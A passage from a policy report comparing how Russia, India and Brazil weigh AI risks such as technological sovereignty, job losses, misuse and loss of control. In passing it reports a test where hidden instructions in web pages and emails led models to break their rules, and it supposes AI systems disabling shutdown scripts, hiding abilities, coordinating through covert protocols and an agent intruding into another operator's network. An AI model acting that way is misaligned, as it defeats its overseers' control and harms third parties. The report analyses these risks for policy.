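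For AI agents, the contributors also want alignment to cover whole chains of actions, including a check on the agent's intentions and possible side effects before it uses a tool. They cite a large public test in which people got 22 models to break their own rules more than 60,000 times. Hidden instructions in web pages, documents and emails worked especially well.

| Risk | HSE University and Sber (2024) | AI Alliance (2025) |
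|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Mentioned, through the field of alignment | Mentioned, in passages on AI agents |
| Misuse | Examined, in a field on AI-assisted hacking | Examined, with research tasks on hacking and deepfakes |
| Economic disruption | Absent, because the team left it out of the project | Examined, as a research challenge on lost jobs |

The Alliance's contributors call loss of control over agents' actions a growing risk, but they do so in a passage mainly about how complex technology affects human thinking. They write more about jobs, and discuss a tax on automation and a basic income. The study's three main conclusions, none of them about safety, cover designing software and hardware together, the rise of agents, and shortages of energy and good data.

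### Strong AI, political risk and military use

The 2024 amendments added a definition of "strong artificial intelligence" to the national strategy, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The definition does not commit the government to a view of the technology's dangers. The fuller discussion comes from academics and engineers, whose writing is expert opinion rather than Russian policy.

In the Alliance's study, experts expect general-purpose AI to emerge gradually as several lines of research converge, whereas China's TC260 framework warned of a sudden jump in intelligence. If the Russian view is right, engineers will have more time to notice and correct problems. The study's list of tasks for general-purpose AI includes recognising and managing deceptive behaviour, which would matter a great deal for control. But the contributors also say that AI systems that improve themselves without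 constant human supervision could speed up progress, while TC260 treats a similar trend as a reason for vigilance.

Most of the political risks in the study concern culture and power. Contributors worry that language models carry the assumptions of the societies that built them and could weaken other countries' identities. They write of "digital colonisation", in which developing countries supply the data but take no part in building the technology. They are also concerned that a few large corporations will collect most of the profit.

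Military use gets less attention. The contributors count drone swarms as a benefit, among the advances they say will transform transport, industry and work in dangerous places. Putin's own statements on security are about who makes the AI. Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development* reports that he wants only Russian-made systems used for national security, so that sensitive data does not go abroad.

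### The case for technological sovereignty

Russia has good reasons to fear dependence on foreign AI. Western sanctions restrict its access to advanced hardware, especially microchips, and Digital Watch reports that the sanctions continue to hold back its AI plans. Access to foreign models is no more secure, as the suspension of Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026 showed.

Dependence on foreign AI also limits a government's power to regulate it. A state that only buys AI can accept or ban a foreign model, but it is unlikely to get the developer to train it differently or open it to inspectors. If all the most capable models come from two or three countries, those countries will largely decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for AI, because the others can object but have nothing to withhold in response.

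Sovereignty could even help a country guard against loss of control. Testing whether an advanced model hides its abilities or resists shutdown requires skilled researchers, a lot of computing power and preferably access to the model's inner workings. A country that trains its own models has all three. A government that has never overseen such work may not know what to ask for when a foreign company says its product is safe.

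Russia turned this argument into law in July 2026. The law covers large models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national", and lets the government restrict some uses, such as state information systems, to models in these categories (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Under the June version of the bill, a Russian company had to build a sovereign model entirely by itself and run it on infrastructure in Russia, while a national model could contain open-source components if the key development work was Russian (www1.ru, *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, 2026).

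### Why a Russian model is not automatically a safe one

These conditions concern where a model comes from, which is a poor guide to how it will behave. A company could build a model in Moscow, run it in a Russian data centre and train it to respect Russian law, and still find that it disables its own shutdown script. Engineers at a power station using the model would then have the same problem as if it had come from California. They might get help faster from a developer in the same country, but only if the developer knew how to fix the problem.

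The rules could also make some systems less safe. If the government allows only Russian models in a sensitive field, operators can't choose a foreign model that has passed stricter tests. The national strategy acknowledges that domestic AI is underdeveloped. A national model may also contain hidden flaws from its foreign open-source components, even though its official status suggests that it is under Russian control.

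Supporters of the law could answer that the government must secure its supply of AI before it can regulate properly, and that it can add safety tests later. It may do so, but the bill's history is not encouraging. The drafters settled who may build the models, but according to www1.ru they dropped mandatory labelling of AI-made content and left liability for a model's results to later regulations. Putin has also warned officials against regulating AI too strictly.

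Putin came closest to addressing the problem of control on 26 November 2026, at a conference in Moscow. *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (Luan, 2026) reports that he proposed updating the national AI strategy for the period to 2036 and made four demands in support of Russian models. One was that the operating systems of all mobile devices in Russia should let users choose an AI model or agent, with domestic products among the options. But Putin also said that the law should define what AI agents may not do without human control and participation. Such a limit would depend on what an agent does, not where it was made, so it could cover the Russian models that the sovereignty rules leave unexamined. It is still only a proposal, and Putin did not say which actions it should forbid.

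## India: slow growth and lost jobs as the dangers that matter

India's planners, like Russia's, worry about depending on foreign AI, but they worry more about slow economic growth and job losses. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, devoted two AI roadmaps to growth and jobs in autumn 2025. That November, a committee appointed by the electronics ministry covered loss of control and misuse in a separate set of guidelines. The committee chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and saw no need yet for a law on AI.

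### From TIFAC to the Frontier Tech Hub

India's original foresight body is the Technology Information, Forecasting and Assessment Council (TIFAC), which works under the science department. Its Technology Vision 2035, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi released in January 2016, is now out of date as a guide to official thinking about advanced AI.

NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub has since taken up the subject. NITI Aayog says the hub exists to anticipate "mega technology shifts" and prepare India to use them for inclusive growth, stronger supply chains and national security. The hub's remit covers the risks of each technology as well as the opportunities. It lists only 13 staff, one on secondment from industry, and it wrote both AI roadmaps with help from consultancies. Both roadmaps are long-range strategies rather than foresight exercises proper, because their forecasts come from economic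 models rather than a Delphi survey.

### A growth target and the gap AI should fill

The Indian government wants the country to become "Viksit Bharat", or "developed India", by 2047. In NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat*, published in September 2025, the hub and the consultancy McKinsey estimate how much AI could contribute to that goal. They expect output in 2035 to be $6.6 trillion if the economy keeps growing at 5.7% a year, and $8.3 trillion if it grows at the 8% the government wants. On this view, the danger is that India falls $1.7 trillion short of the higher figure.

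Both figures follow from compound growth over 11 years, starting from about $3.6 trillion in 2024:

3.6 × 1.057¹¹ ≈ 6.6 and 3.6 × 1.08¹¹ ≈ 8.4

The second result differs slightly from the published figure because of rounding. NITI Aayog expects AI to close much of the gap in three ways. The dollar values below are its percentages applied to $1.7 trillion.

| Use of AI | Share of the gap | Value in 2035 |
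|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption across industries | 30–35% | $510–595 billion |
| Research and development | at least 20–30% | $340–510 billion |
| New kinds of technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion |
| Total | 65–85% | $1.1–1.4 trillion |

On these figures, AI would raise annual growth from 5.7% to between 7.2% and 7.6%. That would be a large increase, but it would still fall short of the target, and other reforms would have to make up the difference.

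The first row has the most detailed reasoning. The analysts calculated output per worker in 2022 for each of 16 sectors. They then used a McKinsey model of about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities to estimate how much of the work AI and robots would take over by 2035. Finally, they assumed that workers whose tasks were automated would find other work in the same sector and produce about as much as before.

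Suppose a sector employs 100 people who each produce $10,000 worth of goods a year, and AI takes over 20% of the work. In the model, the machines and 80 of the workers still produce the original $1 million. The other 20 move to new tasks and add $200,000, or $160,000 under the most cautious assumption, which reduces the gain by a fifth. If those 20 become unemployed instead, the sector's output stays at $1 million.

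The extra growth in the model is therefore the output of displaced workers in their new jobs, and the model assumes they all find one. Companies could spend the money they save by using AI elsewhere and so create jobs in other sectors. That has often happened over decades, but a forecast for 2035 needs evidence that it will happen within ten years.

The estimate of $500–600 billion depends on two other weak assumptions. The first is that India will adopt AI faster, although NITI Aayog acknowledges that the country has been slow to do so in the past. The second is that there will be enough demand for the extra goods. NITI Aayog concedes in the chapter on manufacturing that productivity gains will achieve little unless trade and industrial policy create that demand. The model also subtracts nothing for accidents, cyberattacks or a sudden loss of access to foreign AI, so it cannot show whether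 faster adoption would be worth the added risk.

Most of the "key risks" that NITI Aayog lists for banking are obstacles to adoption. They include old computer systems, patchy data, customers who grow tired of giving consent, a shortage of shared tools, and small banks that cannot afford skilled staff. Only one is mainly about what AI might do. If banks use AI agents without clear roles, training and limits, the agents could make errors and destabilize the banks' systems. NITI Aayog suggests attacking AI systems to test them, rehearsing fallback plans, and having outsiders audit high-risk systems. It proposes these precautions to protect customers and keep banks running, but they would also help against an agent that resisted correction.

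*AI for Viksit Bharat* says more about employment. It cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 69 million jobs would be created worldwide within five years and 83 million disrupted. It suggests annual maps of changing occupations, personal learning accounts and trials of insurance against lost wages. On the priority scale, the paper examines economic disruption, but its growth estimate depends on the disruption being brief.

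### Six million technology jobs or ten million

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, published in October 2025, covers technology workers and customer service staff, two groups that India's export industry employs in very large numbers.

| Sector | Jobs in 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, if India acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
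| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The Roadmap gives two figures for the possible gain in technology jobs. In a foreword, Debjani Ghosh, who leads the hub, writes of "up to 4 million new opportunities", but the introduction puts the gain at 2 million. The smaller number fits the rise from today's workforce to 10 million. The larger one equals the difference between the two scenarios, so it includes existing jobs that India would keep rather than lose.

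The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) studied more than 35 trial projects at its clients to estimate AI's effect on work. AI raised productivity across software development by 10–20%, and by as much as 50–60% for simple applications. The Roadmap illustrates the effect on individuals with two imagined workers. Rekha, a junior engineer in Pune, tests software, and AI can already do most of her tasks. Aman handles first-line technical support in Chennai, and NITI Aayog says that AI could already replace him "seamlessly". Both would have to move up to more complex work. These findings are from 2025 or earlier, and AI agents have become far better at writing software since then.

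The forecast itself depends on two growth rates. NITI Aayog expects the industry's revenue to grow by 3–9% a year and the price that clients pay per full-time worker to grow by 5–8%. Employment changes by the ratio of the two:

worst case: 1.03 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.954, a fall of about 4.6% a year

best case: 1.09 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.038, a rise of about 3.8% a year

From 2025 to 2031, a workforce of 7.75 million would shrink to 5.8 million or grow to 9.7 million, close to the published figures. A small change in either rate determines whether India gains or loses jobs. The government cannot control much of what affects the rates, including foreign demand, geopolitical instability and competition from AI companies in the clients' own countries. Yet Ghosh writes that the difference between the outcomes "lies in the choices we make today".

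NITI Aayog recommends a national AI Talent Mission that would teach AI in schools and universities, retrain workers and attract researchers from abroad. The mission would also work with an existing programme to provide open data and computing power. These may be good policies, but the Roadmap does not estimate how many jobs each would save. The figure of 10 million therefore shows the effect of strong demand on employment, but not how much training would add.

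Industry had a large part in this work. BCG and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, were partners in the report. Five of the seven members of its expert council were executives from IBM, Teleperformance, Infosys, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree, and the other two were a BCG partner and a NITI Aayog official. Nobody on the council represented employees. The executives know better than most civil servants which tasks their companies are automating, but they also stand to gain if the state pays for training and computing power. In November 2026 NASSCOM asked the government for a three-year scheme to help IT companies adapt to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). The industry's interest in state support may help to explain why none of the Roadmap's five main proposals is income support for people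 who lose their jobs, though it does not make the estimates wrong.

### What has happened to the jobs since

Call centres are the best early test of the customer service forecast. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

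A worldwide job total doesn't show whether India will gain or lose jobs, because in NITI Aayog's hopeful scenario work moves there from richer countries. Software can now translate speech and soften accents as people talk, which makes it easier to serve a customer in Ohio from Hyderabad. Automatic translation of listings on eBay raised international exports by 17.5% (Fortune, 2026). Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that easier translation may now be doing the same for labour.

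Recent Indian evidence gives this hope little support. In November 2026 NASSCOM, which had helped to write the Roadmap, reported "structural pressure" on contact centres as customers serve themselves with AI (Times of Oman, *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets*, 2026). The staffing company Quess Corp found that customer support roles at foreign companies' offices in India fell steeply during 2025 (Business Standard, *AI reshapes non-tech GCC jobs as routine roles see sharp declines*, 2026). Neither source gives a national total, but both point towards the lower scenario.

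Revelio Labs also tracked where call centre workers like Aman in middle-income countries go next. Of those who move to other jobs, only 10.8% reach technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The growth model assumes that displaced workers remain about as productive as before, but the lower pay suggests that many do not.

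Technology companies have done better. Software exports now equal 5.2% of India's GDP, up from 3.3% before the pandemic, according to research by the bank ING reported in Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). In the year to March 2026, the technology sector's revenue grew by 6.1% and its permanent jobs by 2.3%, according to the staffing company CIEL HR, cited in Prokerala's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). Revenue per permanent employee therefore rose by about 3.7%, less than the 5–8% a year that NITI Aayog expected for prices. Contract staffing grew by 10.1%, so the year was clearly milder than the worst case.

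The months after that are harder to interpret. India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But headcount at major IT companies fell 3% during 2026, according to data from the staffing company Xpheno reported in Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026). The two counts may cover different companies and periods. HCLTech, one of the largest companies, shrank its workforce by 3,292 between April and June while its revenue was 13.9% higher than a year earlier, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). NASSCOM now expects revenue to grow without a matching rise in staff.

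Job losses are clearest among beginners. India's biggest IT companies are hiring far fewer new graduates, and experts quoted in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) warn that this could leave the industry short of experienced workers later. The bank Nomura is more optimistic about the total. It reports that India has added 2.6 AI jobs for every job lost, according to Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026), but it also warns that new graduates lack the skills those jobs require. The Roadmap was right to single out junior testers and support staff, whose losses a total for the whole sector can hide for years.

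### Loss of control and misuse in the governance guidelines

In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released on 5 November, a committee set up by the ministry sorts AI's dangers into six categories: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Mass unemployment is not among them. The nearest example is a person who loses a job opportunity because a system used inaccurate data.

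The committee discusses loss of control in a short separate passage. It says AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict, so people should be able to review and override their outputs at critical points. Where machines act too fast for this, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers and built-in limits. For critical sectors, it wants regular tests, records of what systems have done and procedures for reporting problems.

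In a passage on foresight, the committee also warns that advanced AI systems could create "covert protocols" for communicating with one another and work together in ways that cause a "disruptive loss of control". This danger is more specific than any in Japan's latest survey. Human approval offers limited protection against it, because systems that coordinate in secret would not submit the relevant decisions to a person. Audit records would help only if the systems could not alter them.

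The committee is more urgent and concrete about misuse. It calls harmful deepfakes a "growing menace" that requires immediate action, and notes that women suffer most from them. It wants police trained to investigate crimes that involve AI, and experts to develop global standards for proving where content comes from. It also asks for a review of India's law against prenatal sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The committee thinks existing law covers many such harms, including the use of deepfakes to impersonate people.

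The guidelines' general principle is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India favours self-regulation and voluntary measures over the strict rules of the European Union's AI Act. But the committee leaves room for binding rules later, and recommends that officials "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors. On the priority scale, the guidelines examine loss of control and prioritise misuse, which existing criminal and technology laws cover.

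Later official summaries have changed the wording without a clear change of direction. In December 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI's risks, but left out loss of control. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), a summary issued in February just before India hosted the AI Impact Summit, includes it again. The committee had written that humans should have "final control" over AI as far as possible, but the bureau wrote "meaningful control". That is vaguer, since a person can have meaningful influence over a system without having the last word. On the other hand, the bureau changed "require human oversight" to "mandating" it. Press officers may have chosen these words for style, so they are weak evidence of a new policy.

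India has made a firmer change in its law. The February summary lists new rules for 2026 on AI-generated content and deepfakes, with faster deadlines for removing harmful material. There are no equivalent rules on loss of control, and the government has scheduled the work that might lead to them last. The bureau's version of the action plan lists horizon scanning and scenario planning for AI as long-term tasks, to follow new institutions, common standards and changes to the law. Officials will therefore make many of their main decisions about AI before they have studied where it may lead.

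### Missing the benefits, or paying for someone else's accident

A poor country has good reason to fear going without AI. The $1.7 trillion in NITI Aayog's forecast comes to more than $1,000 for each of India's roughly 1.5 billion people in 2035 alone. Even a fraction of that could pay for many clinics and schools. Slow growth does familiar harm every year, as children leave school early, illnesses go untreated and graduates can't find work. Runaway AI is uncertain by comparison. If India held back, it would give up the benefits of AI and remain almost as exposed to the danger, because companies in other countries build the most capable systems. According to the guidelines' foreword, computing power, data and models belong to "a few global players".

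Even if all of this is true, it may not justify giving the danger a low priority. If an AI system escaped control in an American or Chinese data centre and began attacking banks and power grids, it could attack Indian ones too. Indians would be harmed even though their government had no say in how the developer tested the system or when it released it. They might suffer more than people in richer countries, since poor households have less savings to live on while payment systems are down. The committee wants to connect AI to India's digital public infrastructure, which includes the national identity and payment systems. That would bring services to people who lack them, but it would also make a failure more damaging.

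India cannot prevent such an accident by holding back, so it has reason to seek influence over the countries and companies that can. It can do this without giving up growth. The largest part of NITI Aayog's estimate that comes with a worked model depends on banks, factories and other employers adopting AI, much of it already demonstrated. For example, a service that advises farmers in Marathi does not require developers abroad to rush out a system they cannot reliably shut down.

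India's method of assessing risk makes this harder to see. The committee wants a framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", with a national database of AI incidents to supply it. That approach is sensible for deepfakes and biased decisions, and it would keep India from copying foreign rules that do not suit it. But a loss of control that starts abroad will not appear in an Indian database until it has reached India. To prepare for it, officials would need to study near misses in foreign laboratories now, along with the scenarios the action plan leaves for later.

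## Brazil: inequality between countries and interference from abroad

Brazil's official documents treat AI mainly as a source of power that a few countries and companies control and everyone else has to buy. The Brazilian Intelligence Agency (ABIN) expects competition over AI to have a lasting effect on relations between rich and poor countries. It also warns that foreign governments could use Brazil's dependence on their technology companies to interfere in its politics. ABIN covers disinformation and cyberattacks in detail, but its chapters on AI do not discuss systems that people can no longer control.

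### Several bodies looking ahead

The economic research institute Ipea published its *Brasil 2035* scenarios in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. *Use of Foresight techniques in Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change in Brazil* (2025), a presentation by CGEE, the science ministry's think tank, summarises them. Ipea involved 880 people and built four scenarios around 17 key uncertainties. In "Vai Levando", roughly "muddling through", the country drifts. In "Crescer é o Lema" ("growth is the motto"), the economy grows but society stays unequal. In "Novo Pacto Social", social policy comes first, and in "Construção", development is sustainable and inclusive.

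The planning ministry is preparing a newer strategy, Brazil 2050. In 2025 it identified 14 global megatrends and 28 uncertainties, 23 of them national, and then began work on scenarios. That same year, an association of planning officials published its own scenarios for 2045. In one, "Inclusão sem Ambição" ("inclusion without ambition"), Brazil exports raw materials and depends on foreign technology.

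The federal government also commissioned a horizon scan to 2035 from the UN Development Programme. The resulting report, *Futuros do Brasil* (República Federativa do Brasil e PNUD, 2026), has 16 themes, from education and employment to biodiversity, but AI is not one of them. In a preface, the management minister, Esther Dweck, writes that AI is leading national institutions to rethink how they work.

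### CGEE's review of foresight on AI

CGEE, a non-profit organisation founded in 2001, presented a review of how Brazilian researchers use foresight on AI and climate change at HSE University's foresight conference in November 2025. The review covered the researchers' subjects and methods, recent books about Brazil's future, the country's AI laboratories and preparations for the UN's COP30 climate conference in Belém. It also counted scientific papers on "climate intelligence", but did not forecast the dangers of AI.

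CGEE found few foresight studies on AI or climate. Brazilian work concentrates on agriculture, nanotechnology and health, and researchers in one field seldom draw on work in another. They mostly count publications, review the literature systematically or write case studies. These methods describe existing research well, but they are likely to miss a danger that few Brazilians have written about.

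The AI laboratories in the presentation have practical aims. One in the Amazon identifies animals in pictures from camera traps, and another predicts extreme rainfall. CGEE found that such groups rarely deal directly with foresight specialists and wants to connect them through a "Foresight Hub". The slides' only concerns about AI relate to its use in foresight, where users who understand data poorly could get biased results. China's CASTED gave similar warnings at a foresight conference that month.

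Paper counts show how uneven research capacity is, even among emerging economies. The BRICS countries, which adopted a joint statement on AI under Brazil's presidency in 2025, produced 49–68% of the world's papers on climate intelligence, depending on the field. Without China, their share was 10–27%.

### The Brazilian AI Plan

CGEE's slides do not mention the Brazilian AI Plan, so they provide no evidence that CGEE's foresight shaped it. Such work could still inform later changes to the plan. According to *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, a set of slides about the plan, a working group monitors its progress, reports every year and can propose changes.

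Credit is the largest source of money, at R$12.72 billion. The national science and technology fund provides R$5.57 billion in grants, and the federal budget should add R$2.90 billion, subject to confirmation each year. Credit suits projects that will earn enough to repay it. Research on keeping AI under control seldom earns revenue, so it would probably have to compete for the grants.

Brazil has struggled to build its own AI capacity. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, reports that the organisers postponed the tender for the plan's R$959 million supercomputer from 8 October to 4 November 2026, after the presidential run-off. A new government could have reviewed the project.

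In September, the federal audit court halted a separate project for a national "sovereign AI" platform by suspending a partnership between the state technology company Serpro and a private firm, MeetKai. Queiroz (2026), in *MeetKai contesta suspensão de IA soberana e destaca transferência de tecnologia*, reports that a competitor had questioned MeetKai's technical ability. MeetKai disputes this and says it has promised to transfer technology to the government. Queiroz (2026), in *Defesa cria IA militar e busca recursos em fundo bilionário da Ciência*, describes a new defence policy on AI that also aims to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers but gives no overall cost.

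### What the Brazil 2050 interviews found

To prepare the 2050 strategy, Brazil's planning ministry, the Ministério do Planejamento e Orçamento, interviewed 22 ministers, officials, academics, business people and other experts for about an hour each. It published their answers without names in February 2025. The ministry and a consultancy, Macroplan, chose the participants, so the answers show what some influential people thought but not how many Brazilians agree with them.

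The ministry's summary lists the advance of digital technology and AI first among four global trends. The opportunities include a larger digital economy, better public and private services, and a bigger role in supplying rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and motors. The risks include "cyber threats and digital vulnerabilities" and threats to democracy, but the summary does not tie them specifically to AI. Mass unemployment and loss of control are not among the listed risks.

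The interviewees mostly propose ways for Brazil to catch up. They want more spending on research, better technical education, retraining for adults and tax incentives for companies that adopt advanced technology. They also name the lack of long-term planning as one of Brazil's weaknesses. On the priority scale, the summary mentions misuse, in the form of cyber threats, but not the other two dangers.

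### How ABIN chooses its threats

ABIN advises the president and coordinates the federal intelligence system. Its edition for 2026, ABIN's *Desafios de Inteligência* (2025), is a public report on risks to Brazil's security. The agency starts with worldwide changes in climate, population and technology, then turns to rivalry between great powers and to South America. It ends with five challenges for the year:

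- the security of the 2026 elections
- the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break
- autonomous cyberattacks by AI agents
- the reorganisation of global supply chains
- technological dependence and foreign interference

For the background chapters, ABIN used public sources and sent five open-ended questionnaires, one of them about technology, to outside experts and officials. The 25 people it thanks by name work at universities, military colleges, ministries and other public bodies, and none lists an AI company as an employer. ABIN's analytical departments chose the five challenges based on the advice they thought the government would need. Teams produced simple scenarios in a structured exercise, and specialists then wrote fuller assessments. ABIN published only the parts that are not secret, so its view of AI may be wider than the public report suggests.

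ABIN (2025) calls the report "prospective" in its journal, but the report covers one year and does not aim to produce scenarios, so it is a threat assessment rather than a foresight exercise proper. However, the agency defines security broadly. Its definition covers risks and vulnerabilities as well as threats, and includes harm to the population and to economic development. An AI accident would fit this definition.

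### Why the AI race could divide countries for a long time

In the preface, ABIN's director-general, Luiz Fernando Corrêa, writes that the race to lead in AI will have a lasting effect on relations between "central" and "peripheral" countries. The chapter on supply chains explains this division. As globalisation advanced in the 1990s, rich countries kept design, patents and brands, which brought the highest profits. Poorer countries supplied raw materials, cheap labour and simpler goods. Taiwan and South Korea moved up through industrial policy and investment in skills, but Brazil lost industry and came to rely more on exports of oil, soya and iron ore.

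ABIN sees a similar division in digital technology. Foreign companies collect valuable data from Brazilians and sell Brazil the processors, cloud storage and identity systems it needs. Their contracts can limit audits, keep code secret and make it hard to move data to another supplier. A supplier's home government can also pass laws forcing the company to hand over data. ABIN does not estimate how wide the gap will become, but it could last, partly because a country that cannot inspect a system or take its data elsewhere has little power to demand better terms.

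Dependence also makes deliberate interference easier. A foreign state could influence public debate through the algorithms that select what people see online, spy on data in the cloud, or threaten to switch off essential services. ABIN describes how such a state might combine these methods. The state first steals information about weaknesses in Brazil's electricity network, then spreads rumours that a blackout is coming and briefly cuts the power to an industrial area. Because the public is already frightened, the government may give in to demands without a full-scale attack.

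The agency recommends that Brazil keep control of critical technology and buy the rest. It wants Brazil to ask foreign companies to transfer technology, store sensitive data locally and allow audits of their algorithms in return for access to its large market.

### Deepfakes and AI agents that attack

ABIN thinks AI worsens the danger of false claims about elections. Such claims have spread since 2018 and contributed to the invasion of government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. Generative AI now lets people with little skill or money make convincing recordings of candidates saying things they never said. ABIN thinks such recordings will spread faster than journalists or officials can check them, and doubts that regulation will work well.

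The chapter on cyberattacks describes AI agents that plan attacks, carry them out and adapt to defences without continuous human direction. These agents could let people who can barely program write malware and choose victims from huge sets of stolen data.

AI agents could also hide who was responsible for an attack. Investigators usually identify attackers by their habits, such as code they have used before. An AI agent can write new code each time, or leave comments in another language to make a rival state look guilty. A government that cannot tell a criminal gang from a foreign army may retaliate against the wrong country, or not dare to respond. ABIN fears that such disputes could lead to armed conflict.

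This chapter comes closest to discussing loss of control. The agency complains that competition between powers such as the United States and China leads companies to release ever more powerful models quickly, without risk assessments or global rules to make them safe. It even refers to "existential risks" to national security. But its concern is attackers who exploit the models, and the agents in its examples do what their users want. One remedy it proposes is to build autonomous defensive agents that respond at machine speed. The chapter does not discuss what would happen if such an agent made a mistake, such as cutting off a hospital's network.

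| Danger | Who causes it in ABIN's account | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | Political extremists and foreign actors | Prioritised |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Criminals and states | Prioritised |
| Technological dependence | Foreign companies and their governments | Prioritised |
| Military use of AI | Rival armed forces | Mentioned |
| Economic disruption | Nobody in particular | Mentioned |
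| Loss of control | Not discussed | Absent from the chapters on AI |

The grade for economic disruption is generous. ABIN notes that AI is changing industrial processes and supply chains, but does not examine what will happen to workers. Its estimate of about 100,000 lost jobs refers to the effect of American tariffs.

### How the forecast has changed

The first edition, ABIN's *Desafios de Inteligência* (2024), covered 2025. A year later, ABIN says that edition dealt with the climate crisis, population change, the technology race and competition between powers, and also drew attention to organised crime. The agency kept these subjects in the second edition and added the systematic questionnaires. It presents the changes as an update and says the earlier threats remain.

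AI agents were a good choice of priority for 2026. South Korea's government held emergency meetings about AI-assisted hacking in April, four months after the report appeared. ABIN also continued to warn about foreign interference, and in September it rated the risk of American pressure on Brazil's election as critical (Jornal de Brasília, *Abin classifica como crítico risco de pressão dos EUA sobre eleição brasileira*, 2026). ABIN saw this as an intensification of existing influence, according to Bahia Notícias' *Abin alerta governo e TSE sobre nível 'crítico' de escalada de pressão*. The rating does not independently confirm the earlier forecast, because the same agency made both.

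The third edition, published on 3 December 2026, covers two years instead of one. Jornal da Mídia's *Abin vê disputa por IA e terras raras como desafio* (2026) reports that the global contest over AI and strategic technologies is one of Brazil's main challenges. ABIN now also presents rare earths as a chance to gain technological independence.

### What an intelligence agency may miss

Intelligence officers are trained to ask who might want to harm the country. This helps them analyse AI-assisted hacking and election interference, where someone has a motive and will adapt to the defences, but it helps less with accidents, which no one intends.

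Suppose a Brazilian power company asks an AI agent to find faults in its network, and the agent breaks into another operator's system to finish the job. China's TC260 describes this kind of case in its latest framework. Investigators in Brazil would find foreign software and unfamiliar code. ABIN gives them three explanations to consider: ordinary criminals, a group backed by a state, or an attacker posing as someone else. If they do not also consider an accident, they may blame a foreign government for an intrusion nobody ordered, which would increase the risk of conflict that worries ABIN.

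ABIN also considers threats that don't come from hostile actors. It devotes a chapter to climate change, which it calls an unconventional security threat. It cites floods that affected 2.4 million people in the state of Rio Grande do Sul in 2024, and average losses from extreme weather of R$13 billion a year. Another chapter covers a danger that is still uncertain, quantum computers that could break today's encryption, which ABIN thinks may be 5 to 15 years away. ABIN includes a "quantum apocalypse", in which an adversary gets such a machine before Brazil has changed its encryption.

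ABIN may leave out loss of control over AI because it has neither an enemy behind it nor a record of damage in Brazil. The agency does cover climate change, which has no enemy behind it but has already done great damage in the country, and quantum code-breaking, which has done no such damage yet but which ABIN can easily imagine an enemy using. Two comparisons cannot prove this explanation, but they suggest that the agency could cover loss of control without changing its role.

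Readers who distrust the government may also dismiss a warning from ABIN, Brazil's intelligence agency, even when the evidence is good, and they cannot check the parts that remain secret. In September 2026 ABIN's staff association criticised the political use of intelligence reports, according to Bahia Notícias' *Profissionais da Abin criticam uso político de relatórios de inteligência*.

### Should dependence and inequality come first?

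Brazil has good reason to put dependence first, as it has already come under foreign pressure. In 2024 the social media platform X disobeyed Brazilian court orders until the country blocked it. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Brazilian goods to as much as 50%, which ABIN, Brazil's intelligence agency, considers a mainly political step. A government that uses tariffs in this way might also restrict access to AI.

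Inequality between countries also affects AI safety. Like India, Brazil shares the risks of AI systems built elsewhere but has little say over those systems. With more computing power and skilled researchers, it could at least use its own test results to argue for stricter rules.

The main objection is that a fairer distribution of AI would not make the technology easier to control. ABIN attributes the release of powerful models without proper risk assessment to competition. If Brazil and other countries race to catch up, they may add to that pressure. They could avoid this by investing first in testing and in modest systems for public services, but they have little reason to do so if their policy measures success by how close they are to the leaders.

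Catching up with richer countries would not necessarily make Brazil more equal. Ipea described this possibility in "Crescer é o Lema", where the economy grows but the benefits are unequal. A Brazilian company could own a successful national AI model while call centre workers in Recife lose their jobs to it. ABIN and the planning ministry would need to examine employment as closely as foreign dependence to anticipate that danger.

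Brazil could deal with part of the objection without changing its priorities. ABIN already wants foreign companies to accept audits in return for access to the Brazilian market. The government could also ask them for the results of tests of whether their models stop when told to, and for prompt reports when an agent exceeds its task. Brazil would need people who can assess these results and reports, and that need is a better reason to build national capacity than the wish to own a model.

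## Which risks come first: the six countries compared with each other and with Western foresight

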